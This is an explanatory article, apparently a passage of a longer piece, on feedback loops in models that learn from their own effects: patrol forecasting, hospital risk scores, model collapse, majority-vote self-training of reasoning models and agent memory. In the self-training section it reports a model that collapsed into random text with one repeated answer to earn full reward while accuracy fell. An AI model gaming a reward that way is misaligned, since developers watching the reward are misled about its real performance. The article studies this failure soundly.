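In the city from the last table, districts A and B have equal crime, but A gets 90% of the patrols. A hypothetical analyst there approves the map every morning. The forecast is that A will produce nine times as many incidents as B, and the analyst confirms that this matches last month's records. That day, officers again find most of their crimes in A. Every forecast the analyst approves is correct, but only as a prediction of what the police will record.

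Local knowledge may not help, since experienced officers have also spent most of their time in A. To notice the problem, someone has to divide the crimes discovered over many days by the number of visits. The officers found 90 crimes in 900 visits to A and 10 in 100 visits to B, which is the same rate. This calculation requires a reliable log of where patrols went, and a field in each crime record that shows whether the source was an officer or a member of the public. Comparing crimes per visit still won't reveal that officers search more people in one district.

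A department could also send a small share of patrols to places chosen at random. These patrols would form a holdout group, a set of cases handled without the model so that people can observe outcomes it didn't influence. For some crimes, a survey of residents offers a check that doesn't involve the police, as the health survey did in Oakland.

Testing the software's accuracy has the same weakness as reviewing its maps. In 2018, a study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to even this out, but the adjusted version matched later crime reports less well. MacDonald said the company didn't adopt it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. He may have been right, but the test couldn't show whether he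 was, because a forecast that spreads patrols more fairly will look less accurate if some areas are over-represented in the records.

### Crime forecasting in 2026

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. Most of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions that year said they no longer used the software. The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas reports in *O crime na era digital* (2026) that some cities have banned predictive policing, but that the state of Alagoas uses similar forecasts to plan patrols. The article gives no evaluation results.

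In February 2026, researchers at the University of South Florida began a pilot with the police in Sarasota, in which an AI system forecasts crime patterns and helps to position patrols in real time. 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report that describes the pilot, says that police now use AI more for investigation than for forecasting. Its examples include PoliceAI, a national centre that the British government launched in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. Searching video from a past crime doesn't create the patrol loop, because the software isn't choosing where officers look for new crimes.

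Choosing which people to stop can create a similar feedback loop. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse financial records and other data to pick out drivers, whom local police then pull over. If those units learn from the searches, they will have results only for the drivers they chose, just as a lender has repayment data only for the people it lent to.

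## Hospitals: a warning that changes the outcome it predicts

A hospital uses forecasts so that staff will act on them and change what happens to the patient, whereas a police forecast can distort the records without changing how much crime there is. Staff record how each patient fared, so the hospital doesn't lack outcomes as a lender does. But each outcome depends partly on how staff responded to the forecast, and the hospital trains the next model on these outcomes.

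Doctors' responses to a prediction can make it less or more likely to come true. A warning of septic shock may lead them to give treatment that prevents the shock, which makes the prediction self-defeating. A forecast of death is self-fulfilling if it leads them to withhold treatment that might have saved the patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical example of each kind of prediction.

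### An alert that works

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and in septic shock the patient's blood pressure collapses. In the first example, a model predicts which patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, and staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what retraining could do. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of pulse, temperature and blood results go into shock without early treatment, and early treatment cuts this to 10%. The system sounds an alert when the predicted risk is above 20%.

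1. The first model trains on records from before the alert existed and estimates the risk at 40%. The alert sounds, staff treat the patients early, and 10% go into shock.
2. The second model trains on those newer records and estimates the risk at 10%. No alert sounds, staff don't treat the patients early, and 40% go into shock.
3. The third model trains on the records from the second period and estimates the risk at 40% again.

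All three models learned from accurate records, but the second one leaves patients without a warning. Training on all past records would only delay the problem. With equal numbers of patients in each period, the estimate would fall from 40% to 25% and then to 20%, and the alert would then stop. Staff who had learned to recognise the pattern might still treat patients who show it without the alert.

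An alert that helps prevent shock also makes the model look inaccurate. The first model predicted shock in 40% of these patients and only 10% had it, so the model would appear to overestimate risk in a routine check. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models whose alerts lead to the most effective treatments may appear the least accurate, and that hospitals may abandon them as a result.

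### A forecast that leads doctors to withhold treatment

The second example concerns ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might not offer it to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%.

A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years, doctors don't offer ECMO to such patients, and more of them die. When the hospital retrains the model on those years, the estimate falls to 0%. If ECMO technology improved in the meantime, the records would contain no transplant patients who had benefited from it.

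This loop can start without a mistake, since the original 9% may have been correct. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a model predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients and doctors give them palliative care instead of trying to cure them.

### Why correct labels do not help

While a reviewer at a nuclear plant can see that the report on the leaking seal concerns safety and correct its label, a reviewer who reads the chart of a treated sepsis patient who did not go into shock will find that the label is already correct. Reviewing every chart instead of a 5% sample would produce the same labels. To estimate the risk without treatment, the next model needs data on what would have happened if staff had not acted, and nobody observed that.

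Doctors' decisions can mislead a model in the same way. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that, among people admitted to hospital with pneumonia, doctors treated those with asthma more aggressively, and fewer of them died as a result. A model trained on such records learns that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. A hospital that used this model to decide who could safely go home might withhold the care that had kept such patients alive.

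The problem affects forecasts more than diagnoses. Treatment can't change whether a patient already had pneumonia when the X-ray was taken, so the label for a diagnostic model stays valid. A diagnostic model can still distort later forecasting models if it moves the sickest patients to the front of the queue and they recover more often.

### When better accuracy means harm

Some doctors already use forecasts to decide whom not to treat. In small-cell lung cancer, prognostic scores such as the Manchester score are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and shows mathematically when such a policy does harm without making the model look worse.

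In the main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

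The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model gives a better forecast to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With invented survival figures for 100 patients of each kind, it changes as follows:

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
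|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 25 | 0.68 |

Fifteen more patients die within six months, and the model's score improves.

The mathematical result assumes that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that it now uses the model to divide patients into two groups and treats only one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment goes to patients with good forecasts and doesn't harm either group, the AUC will stay the same or rise. The new policy is harmful if it takes the treatment away from a group that benefited from it, or gives it to a group that is harmed by it. When a hospital stops giving an effective treatment to patients with poor forecasts, the policy is harmful and the AUC still stays the same or rises. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on old records.

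Under the same assumptions, a change in AUC can mean opposite things:

| Who now gets the treatment | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

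The radiotherapy policy belongs in the first row and the sepsis alert in the last, where a falling AUC is a sign of success. Real wards will often fit none of the rows, because doctors were already treating some patients and not others.

Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with actual rates, gives a better clue. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but 25% did, which shows that something has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its release is useless for treatment decisions, because it hasn't changed any outcomes. But retraining removes the clue, because a new model trained on the later records would correctly predict 25% survival and support the same harmful policy.

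### Simulated retraining in intensive care

The evidence on repeated retraining comes from simulations that start with real patient records and alter some outcomes. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated self-fulfilling predictions using 31,269 intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where about 10% of the patients had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the record from survival to death, as if the patient had received only palliative care. After each update, they reset the model's threshold to flag 20% of recorded survivors and tested it on unaltered records.

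A simplified calculation shows why false alarms increase. Assume that doctors always trust the model and that each new model perfectly learns the latest records. The first model flags 20% of the patients who would have survived, and they die. The second model flags patients like them, plus 20% of the remaining 80%, for a total of 36%. The third flags 49%. But each time the hospital resets the threshold, it calculates a false-alarm rate of 20%, because its records count earlier false alarms as correct predictions.

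In the simulation, the actual false-alarm rate kept growing when doctors trusted the model completely, but grew much more slowly when they were more sceptical. The AUC of a simple model stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while its threshold moved.

Refitting the model on all the data collected so far slowed the growth in false alarms, while refitting it on only the past year's data was among the worst options. Earlier research had recommended the one-year method because it adapted fastest when the same hospital changed its record system. In another test, a model trained on no data after 1997 did better than one updated within the loop, but worse than one updated without a loop. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues,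 2022), warns that updates are essential but can amplify a model's errors unless developers take steps to prevent it.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated self-defeating feedback, in which a model's correct warnings prevent the deaths it predicts. The figures here come from this preprint, later published as the 2023 journal article *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. The study used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems, including Beth Israel Deaconess. For the retraining test, the researchers divided the records into ten equal periods. They trained a model on one period and assumed that a fixed share of its correct warnings prevented deaths in the next. They changed those records from death to survival, retrained the model, and set its threshold to catch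 90% of deaths.

When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%. For every 1,000 survivors, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. Over all the rounds, the averages were:

| Correct warnings that prevent a death | Average specificity |
|---|---|
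| 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 50% | 41% |

Most of the damage came with the first 5%, which is surprising if prevented deaths caused all of it. Neglect, which the simulation also included, may explain part of the drop. The researchers assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk died because staff paid them less attention, and the 0% baseline presumably left this out. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, a 5% rate prevents four or five deaths, and neglect adds about as many among patients who seemed healthy. The next model would then have to flag many more people to catch 90% of all recorded deaths. However, Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect.

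The researchers also found that using one model can make a model trained later perform worse. Of 1,074 deaths in a set of Mount Sinai records, 404 came within three days of an acute kidney injury. The researchers simulated a model that predicted kidney injuries, and assumed that half of its correct warnings prevented the injury. This removed 185 deaths from the records. A new model trained on these records to predict death had a specificity of 54%, compared with 63% without the kidney model. Its developers might never learn why unless the hospital had recorded which patients the kidney model affected.

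A third test ran both models at once without retraining them. When staff act on one model's warning, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction may no longer apply. With staff acting on 75% of warnings, the share of kidney predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 45% to 33%. The researchers recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment.

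*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) also shows mathematically that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leaves the new score miscalibrated. The model's performance may get worse even if the developers' methods of fitting models improve.

Leaving a model unchanged isn't safe either, because patients and treatments change. One hospital withdrew a sepsis model after the COVID-19 pandemic changed its data, and the recommended fix was to retrain it on more patients. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, likewise argue for continual monitoring and updating. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) also consider updates necessary but caution that they may bring new risks.

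### Looking for the loop in working hospitals

Ghassemi and colleagues wrote in a 2018 review that feedback loops were "not yet observed in healthcare", and they kept the statement in a revision that cites work from 2019. By contrast, they say researchers have noted such loops in predictive policing, although the evidence there comes mostly from simulations.

No study since then seems to have followed a complete loop in a working hospital, from a warning through the treatment and the recorded outcome to a worse model. The closest may be a University of Toronto poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025). It examined a model that had been in clinical use and concluded that removing potentially confounded outcomes "may help" to reduce contamination when retraining. This cautious recommendation is weak evidence that anyone has observed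 the loop.

Records from live models are hard to interpret. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, including one that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, readmissions may have begun to fall below the predicted number. Care could have improved or the model could have become less accurate, and the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions isn't enough to tell which.

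The other model predicted suicidal thoughts and attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had started to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was 22. Vanderbilt planned to retrain this model on newer data. If staff had prevented some attempts after a warning, the new data would record those patients as people who did not attempt suicide. Davis and colleagues list this kind of biased feedback among the unsolved problems.

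In a more recent field study, *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Calibration got worse in all four, and the decline was linked more closely to changes in workflow, such as missing or late data, than to changes in the patients. But the study excluded any system that its operators had retrained, so it can't show what retraining does.

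The loop may be rare in hospitals partly because many models there stay fixed for long periods. It may also be hard to find because hospitals don't record enough. If a model's accuracy falls after release, staff can't tell a loop from ordinary data drift unless they know who received a warning, who saw it and what they did about it.

### Recording what clinicians did

Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking which predictions staff act on. With these records, a hospital could tell whether its sepsis alert looks inaccurate because staff followed it and patients recovered, or because the alert was wrong. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid as also calling for guidelines from government agencies.

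Developers can use the records to add a feature to the next model that shows whether staff acted on an earlier prediction for a patient, or to remove patients whose predictions staff acted on from the training data. In the simulated retraining, these remedies mostly restored one measure of accuracy but not the lost specificity. Models also tended to rely too heavily on the added feature, and then did worse on new patients.

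Removing patients from the training data creates another problem. If the hospital didn't record which warnings staff followed, it may have to remove everyone who received one. If the model catches 90% of deaths, the hospital would discard 90% of the patients who were going to die, including those whom treatment saved. The next model would then be trained to predict death mainly from cases the previous model missed.

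Adam and colleagues nevertheless found that removing every flagged patient worked best in their simulation, and almost as well as removing only the records they had falsified. Their model kept its original training data, which included genuine deaths. Removing flagged patients also improved the AUC when there was no feedback loop, so the result may not hold for other records.

They also propose a statistical test for the loop, which checks whether the model's recall, the share of recorded deaths it predicted, has risen since its release. Suppose a model flags 70 of the 100 patients who would die anyway, and 180 more patients die because doctors trust its false alarms. Recall then rises from 70% to 250 out of 280, or 89%. An operator would normally welcome this increase. The test is of little use for the sepsis alert, which lowers recall by preventing the cases it correctly predicts.

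### Predicting the outcome with and without treatment

Causal modelling tries to estimate what would happen to the same patient under different treatments. Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach "prediction under intervention". In the sepsis example, a causal model would estimate a 40% risk without early treatment and a 10% risk with it. The alert would depend on the first estimate, and the recovery of treated patients would affect only the second.

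The effect of the treatment is hard to separate from the reasons doctors gave it. Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded data, but 50 of them look very ill to an experienced nurse. Without treatment, 60% of those 50 would go into shock, compared with 20% of the others. Staff treat only the patients who look ill, which reduces their risk to 20%. The records show shock in 20% of both treated and untreated patients, so the treatment appears to do nothing, although it prevented 20 cases.

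A causal model can correct for this only if someone recorded how ill the patients looked. Otherwise it has to rely on the assumption, as most reject-inference methods do, that the recorded data explain the decision. Ghassemi and colleagues note that gathering more data can't test such an assumption. Randomised trial data avoid the problem, but few hospitals have such data for the treatments that follow an alert.

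If staff treat every patient who sets off the alert, the hospital gets no new information about the risk without treatment, so the 40% figure will rest on increasingly old records.

### Trials, holdout groups and the ethical objection

A hospital can get the missing outcomes by randomly choosing some patients to treat without the model. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole wards, teams or hospitals to work with or without the model. Such trials show directly whether patients do better with the model, which the AUC can't. But they are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

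A trial also ends, so a hospital that keeps retraining its model would need a permanent holdout group to get unaffected outcomes every year. The model could still score these patients, but staff would give them the usual care without seeing the scores. Developers could then weight the holdout patients to represent everyone else, as Stripe did with the payments it released.

Stripe's method costs money, but in a hospital the same method could harm patients. If the alert works as well as in the sepsis example, 40 of every 100 such patients in the holdout group will go into shock instead of 10. The hospital would have allowed 30 preventable cases to keep its data clean. Adam and colleagues also object to random decisions on practical grounds, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently. They conclude that clinics would not accept randomisation even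 if it could solve the problem.

The ethical objection to a holdout group is strong when the hospital knows that the model helps, but often the hospital doesn't know. Balcarcel and colleagues report that few intensive-care models have improved patients' outcomes, and they criticise the rush to build models into record systems as though this carried no risk. If the model resembles the one for radiotherapy, patients in the holdout group are better off. Until someone has tested the model, the hospital can't say which group is at a disadvantage, and doctors accept randomised drug trials for the same reason.

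Randomising whole wards also answers much of the practical objection, because similar patients on the same ward get the same kind of care. Doctors can still recognise and treat sepsis in the holdout group, as they did before the hospital had the model.

These replies are much weaker once a trial has shown a clear benefit. The hospital could then limit the holdout group to patients just above the alert threshold, for whom the benefit is least certain. But this would reveal little about the patients at highest risk, who would be harmed most if the model wrongly learned that they were safe.

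Holdout groups can also be too small. An intensive-care unit with 1,000 patients a year, a 10% death rate and a 5% holdout group would see about five deaths in that group each year, far too few to train a model. Hospitals would have to pool their data. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could use existing health information exchanges to monitor and update models together, and the same arrangement might work for holdout groups. Hospitals that have not yet adopted the model could also supply outcomes without withholding warnings from anyone, provided their patients and usual treatments are similar enough.

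## Language models and agents that learn from their own answers

A hospital's records depend partly on doctors and patients, so some of what the next model learns comes from outside the old one. A language model can write a whole training example by itself, and that text may end up in a later model's training data. Developers may also reward a model for agreeing with its own answers, or let it store its past work and consult that work on later tasks.

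### Training on generated text

Google's watermark for machine translations was an early attempt to stop a system from learning from its own text on the web. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to mark a system's output so that its developers can recognise it later. The mark survives small edits, and developers can make it easier to detect by accepting somewhat lower translation quality.

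An invented example shows how such a mark can work. A translation system often has several good wordings for a sentence, so it can favour those that a secret rule classes as "even". Human translators don't know the rule and choose even wordings about half the time. If 40 of the 50 sentences on a web page are even, the developers can leave the page out of the training data, because the probability that human translators would choose at least that many even wordings by chance is about one in 84,000.

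The watermark shows where text came from, as a field in the plant's database does for labels, but it works even after the text has left the company. It doesn't help identify text from other companies' systems, which carry a different watermark or none.

Without such a filter, the output of successive models may deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* describes the best-known experiments, published in 2024 by Ilia Shumailov of the University of Oxford and his colleagues. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's responses to prompts. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about 14th-century architecture with a list of types of jackrabbit. When the team kept some of the original data, the decline was minor.

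Rare material is likely to disappear first. Suppose that one of 1,000 training articles is about hairless cats. A model that reproduces every topic in the right proportion on average still has a 37% chance of writing nothing about hairless cats in its own 1,000 articles. If that happens, a model trained only on those articles can't bring the topic back. When each model trains only on the previous model's articles, there is an 83% chance that the topic has gone by the ninth generated set. The sampling models that Taori and Hashimoto found to be stable have the same weakness, because they preserve proportions only on average.

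*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this kind of loss statistical approximation error and lists two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit the model is capable of. All three kinds of error build up over the generations.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in an idealised case, where the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and each generation's output completely replaces the previous data:

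expected distance from the real data ≥ 1 − exp(−*T*² × *d* / (128π × *n*))

*T* is the number of generations, *d* is the effective number of dimensions in the data, and *n* is the smallest sample size. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the guaranteed distance is only 0.002 after nine generations, but 0.63 after 200. The theorem shows that collapse comes eventually, but it doesn't explain why Shumailov's model was producing nonsense by the ninth generation.

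### What changes when developers keep the real data

Critics of the collapse experiments point out that developers can add generated text to their human-written data instead of replacing it. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which this was enough to prevent collapse.

A simple calculation shows why it could be. Suppose that each model only has to estimate an average, such as the average length of a sentence, and that each generation writes a batch of text as large as the original one. Let the first model's squared error be 1. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds another error of that size. If the developers keep everything, the batch numbered *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the data, so it adds just 1/*t*²:

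| Generation | Squared error if each batch replaces the last | Squared error if developers keep every batch | Human share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 9th | 9 | 1.54 | 11% |
| 100th | 100 | 1.63 | 1% |

The error in the third column never exceeds 1.65, even when nearly all the data are synthetic. *The Deterministic Horizon* similarly concludes that as little as 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

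This works because random errors partly cancel out. If every model shifts the average in the same direction, as when the plant's classifier keeps missing one kind of leak, the old data slow the drift but don't stop it. By the 100th generation, the training data would be off by about four times the shift that one model adds, compared with 99 times without the old data. To stop the drift, developers need new human-written data in every round, as in the limit that Taori and Hashimoto proved.

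Researchers still disagreed about model collapse in 2026, partly because they used "collapse" for different things. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. A model can hit this limit without ever writing nonsense. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* also warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but it cites another proof that training remains stable with a high enough share of real data.

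*SynthSentry* notes that most of the remedies also assume a developer who controls the whole loop, knows which model generated the text, or has correct labels. A developer who collects text from the open web may meet none of these conditions, and may not know how much of the text is synthetic.

The evidence from released models is weaker than the evidence from experiments. The essay *Dream machine* (2026) calls the evidence from released models "mixed" and says the large platform companies mostly haven't disclosed how much generated text they filter out. It also quotes an estimate that bots account for 51% of web traffic, but traffic measures visits, not the text models train on.

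Shumailov told Science News that ordinary users were unlikely to notice model collapse, because companies check their data closely for drift. He was more concerned about people who train their own small models. The companies' checks should catch obvious errors, such as jackrabbits in an article about architecture, but the gradual loss of a rare topic would be much harder to spot.

### Rewarding the majority answer

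Some developers deliberately train a model on its own answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Normally, a program gives the reward by comparing each answer with the known correct one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, removed the correct answers and used a vote instead:

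1. The model writes 32 solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. A program finds the most common final answer and treats it as correct.
3. Each solution that ends with this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model votes on the next problems.

Suppose the model solves a problem correctly in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different. The vote picks the correct answer, and training makes it more common. On another problem, the model is right in 30% of attempts but makes the same mistake in 45%, so the vote picks the mistake and training reinforces it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is correct.

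Shafayat and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They trained it separately on three sets of problems and measured its accuracy on competition problems outside those sets. With each training set, the self-trained model was, at its best, about twice as accurate as the original. With two of them, it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

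The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. The self-trained model's accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. A model trained with the correct answers kept improving, and the self-trained model's peak was about 75% of that model's final performance. The same collapse occurred on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data.

After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text and then gave the same final answer to nearly every question. Since all 32 solutions agreed, it received the full reward. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well. The test score in Khritankov's house-price simulation was misleading in the same way.

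In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote sometimes reasoned correctly but still gave "0" as its final answer, because its attempts agreed on that answer. Its accuracy improved briefly, then fell almost to zero.

Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and measured the model's accuracy on them during training. The best stopping point on this set was close to the best one for all the other tests. A developer may therefore need far fewer human labels to detect a feedback loop than to train without one.

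They could also prevent the collapse by letting the original model vote once and training on those fixed answers. This breaks the loop because the labels no longer depend on the model being trained. Training was more stable, and accuracy was about the same. The result fits the work of Das and colleagues on relabelling, which suggests that the first round brings most of the benefit. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse.

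It is unclear how far the early gains extend to other models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except one specialised in mathematics eventually failed when researchers used its own votes or confidence as the reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says the question of when such training works "remains unsettled". It also cites evidence that models can gain from rewards unrelated to correctness, or from having seen the test problems in their original training data. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have little to do with the vote.

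### How an agent can learn without retraining

An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Many agents keep a memory of past tasks and look up similar ones before they start. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe the process in terms that reduce to two lines:

actions = model(fixed weights, new task, records retrieved from memory)

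new memory = old memory + (task, actions, outcome)

The agent's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, never change here. But its actions also depend on the records it retrieves from memory, and its earlier actions produced those records, so the memory takes the place of training data.

Suppose the nuclear plant replaced its classifier with such an agent, which looks up the four most similar past reports before it decides on a new one. It files the leaking seal as "not significant" and stores the case. When another seal leaks, the first report is among the closest matches, and the agent makes the same decision. It now has two wrong examples for the third leak. The system has in effect updated itself after every report, although nobody has retrained it. EPRI advises against continuous training for this kind of system, and here the plant doesn't even have a new version to test.

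In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents on long series of tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. They compared four rules for what to store:

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (a fixed set of initial examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
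| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that matched the known correct result | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. Storing every case was worse than storing nothing, though only very slightly for network attacks. All three agents did best with strict checking.

The researchers describe the strict check as human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each result with the correct one. The last row therefore shows what a perfect check could achieve. In normal use, a reviewer would make mistakes, and a doctor asking about hospital records wouldn't already know the answer.

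Approval by a language model was much less reliable. In the hospital test, the agent answered about 750 of 2,392 questions correctly, but the memory gained 1,781 cases, so at least 1,000 of the approved cases must have been wrong. Accuracy was still nearly double that with the fixed memory, perhaps because the correct cases were useful enough to make up for the wrong ones. The driving agent did worse with this check than with no new cases.

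Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call experience-following. The more closely a stored task resembles the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. A larger memory contains closer matches, so the agent copies more, including the mistakes.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases but replaced its old outputs with the correct routes. The difference between the two versions kept growing when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model's approval. With strict checking, the difference shrank, and the agent eventually did slightly better with its own successful cases than with the correct routes.

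Whether deleting bad cases later helps also depends on the quality of the check, since an unreliable judge can delete good examples as well as admit bad ones. When the researchers removed cases that had led to poor results when the agent used them as examples, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% with the language model as judge.

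### When the agent turns cases into rules

Raw cases are long, so many agents summarise them as rules, such as "seal leaks at low pressure need no action". Such a rule may omit the conditions that made it true. Wang and colleagues warn that deleting a bad rule may not remove the error. The agent has stored the actions it took under the rule, and if it later summarises those cases, it can derive the same rule again.

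They compared agents that wrote temporary guidance for each task and then discarded it with agents that kept it for later. The tests used simulated household chores and online shopping:

| Model and task | Success when the agent discarded its guidance | Success when it kept the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
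| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The comparison shows that keeping the guidance did harm in these tests, but not that bad rules led to more bad rules. To examine that, Wang and colleagues traced which rules had been available when the agent created the cases behind each new rule. In most settings, new rules were more often suspect if any of those earlier rules were suspect. Wang and colleagues treat this only as an association, since difficult tasks could produce both the earlier and the later suspect rules. Discarding the rules doesn't completely remove the loop, because the agent still keeps the cases they influenced.

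Summaries can go wrong even when every case they draw on is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it rewrite its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, which seems to be a slip for the share it still solved.) When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

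The repeated rewriting therefore caused the damage. Each new version of the notes is based partly on the last, so an early misunderstanding can shape all later versions. Checking the cases before storing them wouldn't prevent this, because they were already correct.

More capable models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their own memories, including the right to delete notes:

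| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four agents improved at first and then declined, but Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with a memory than without one. A developer who tested the agents early would have concluded that memory helped all of them.

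*Hippo* (2026) reports the same rise and fall but gives almost the opposite explanation. It attributes the fall to agents accumulating experience without consolidating it, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the raw cases worked about as well as the summarising methods they tested. *Hippo* got better results by selecting which experiences to learn from and revising the existing memory. The two studies may be compatible if careful consolidation helps and automatic rewriting after every task makes performance worse, but neither study establishes how an agent can tell the two apart.

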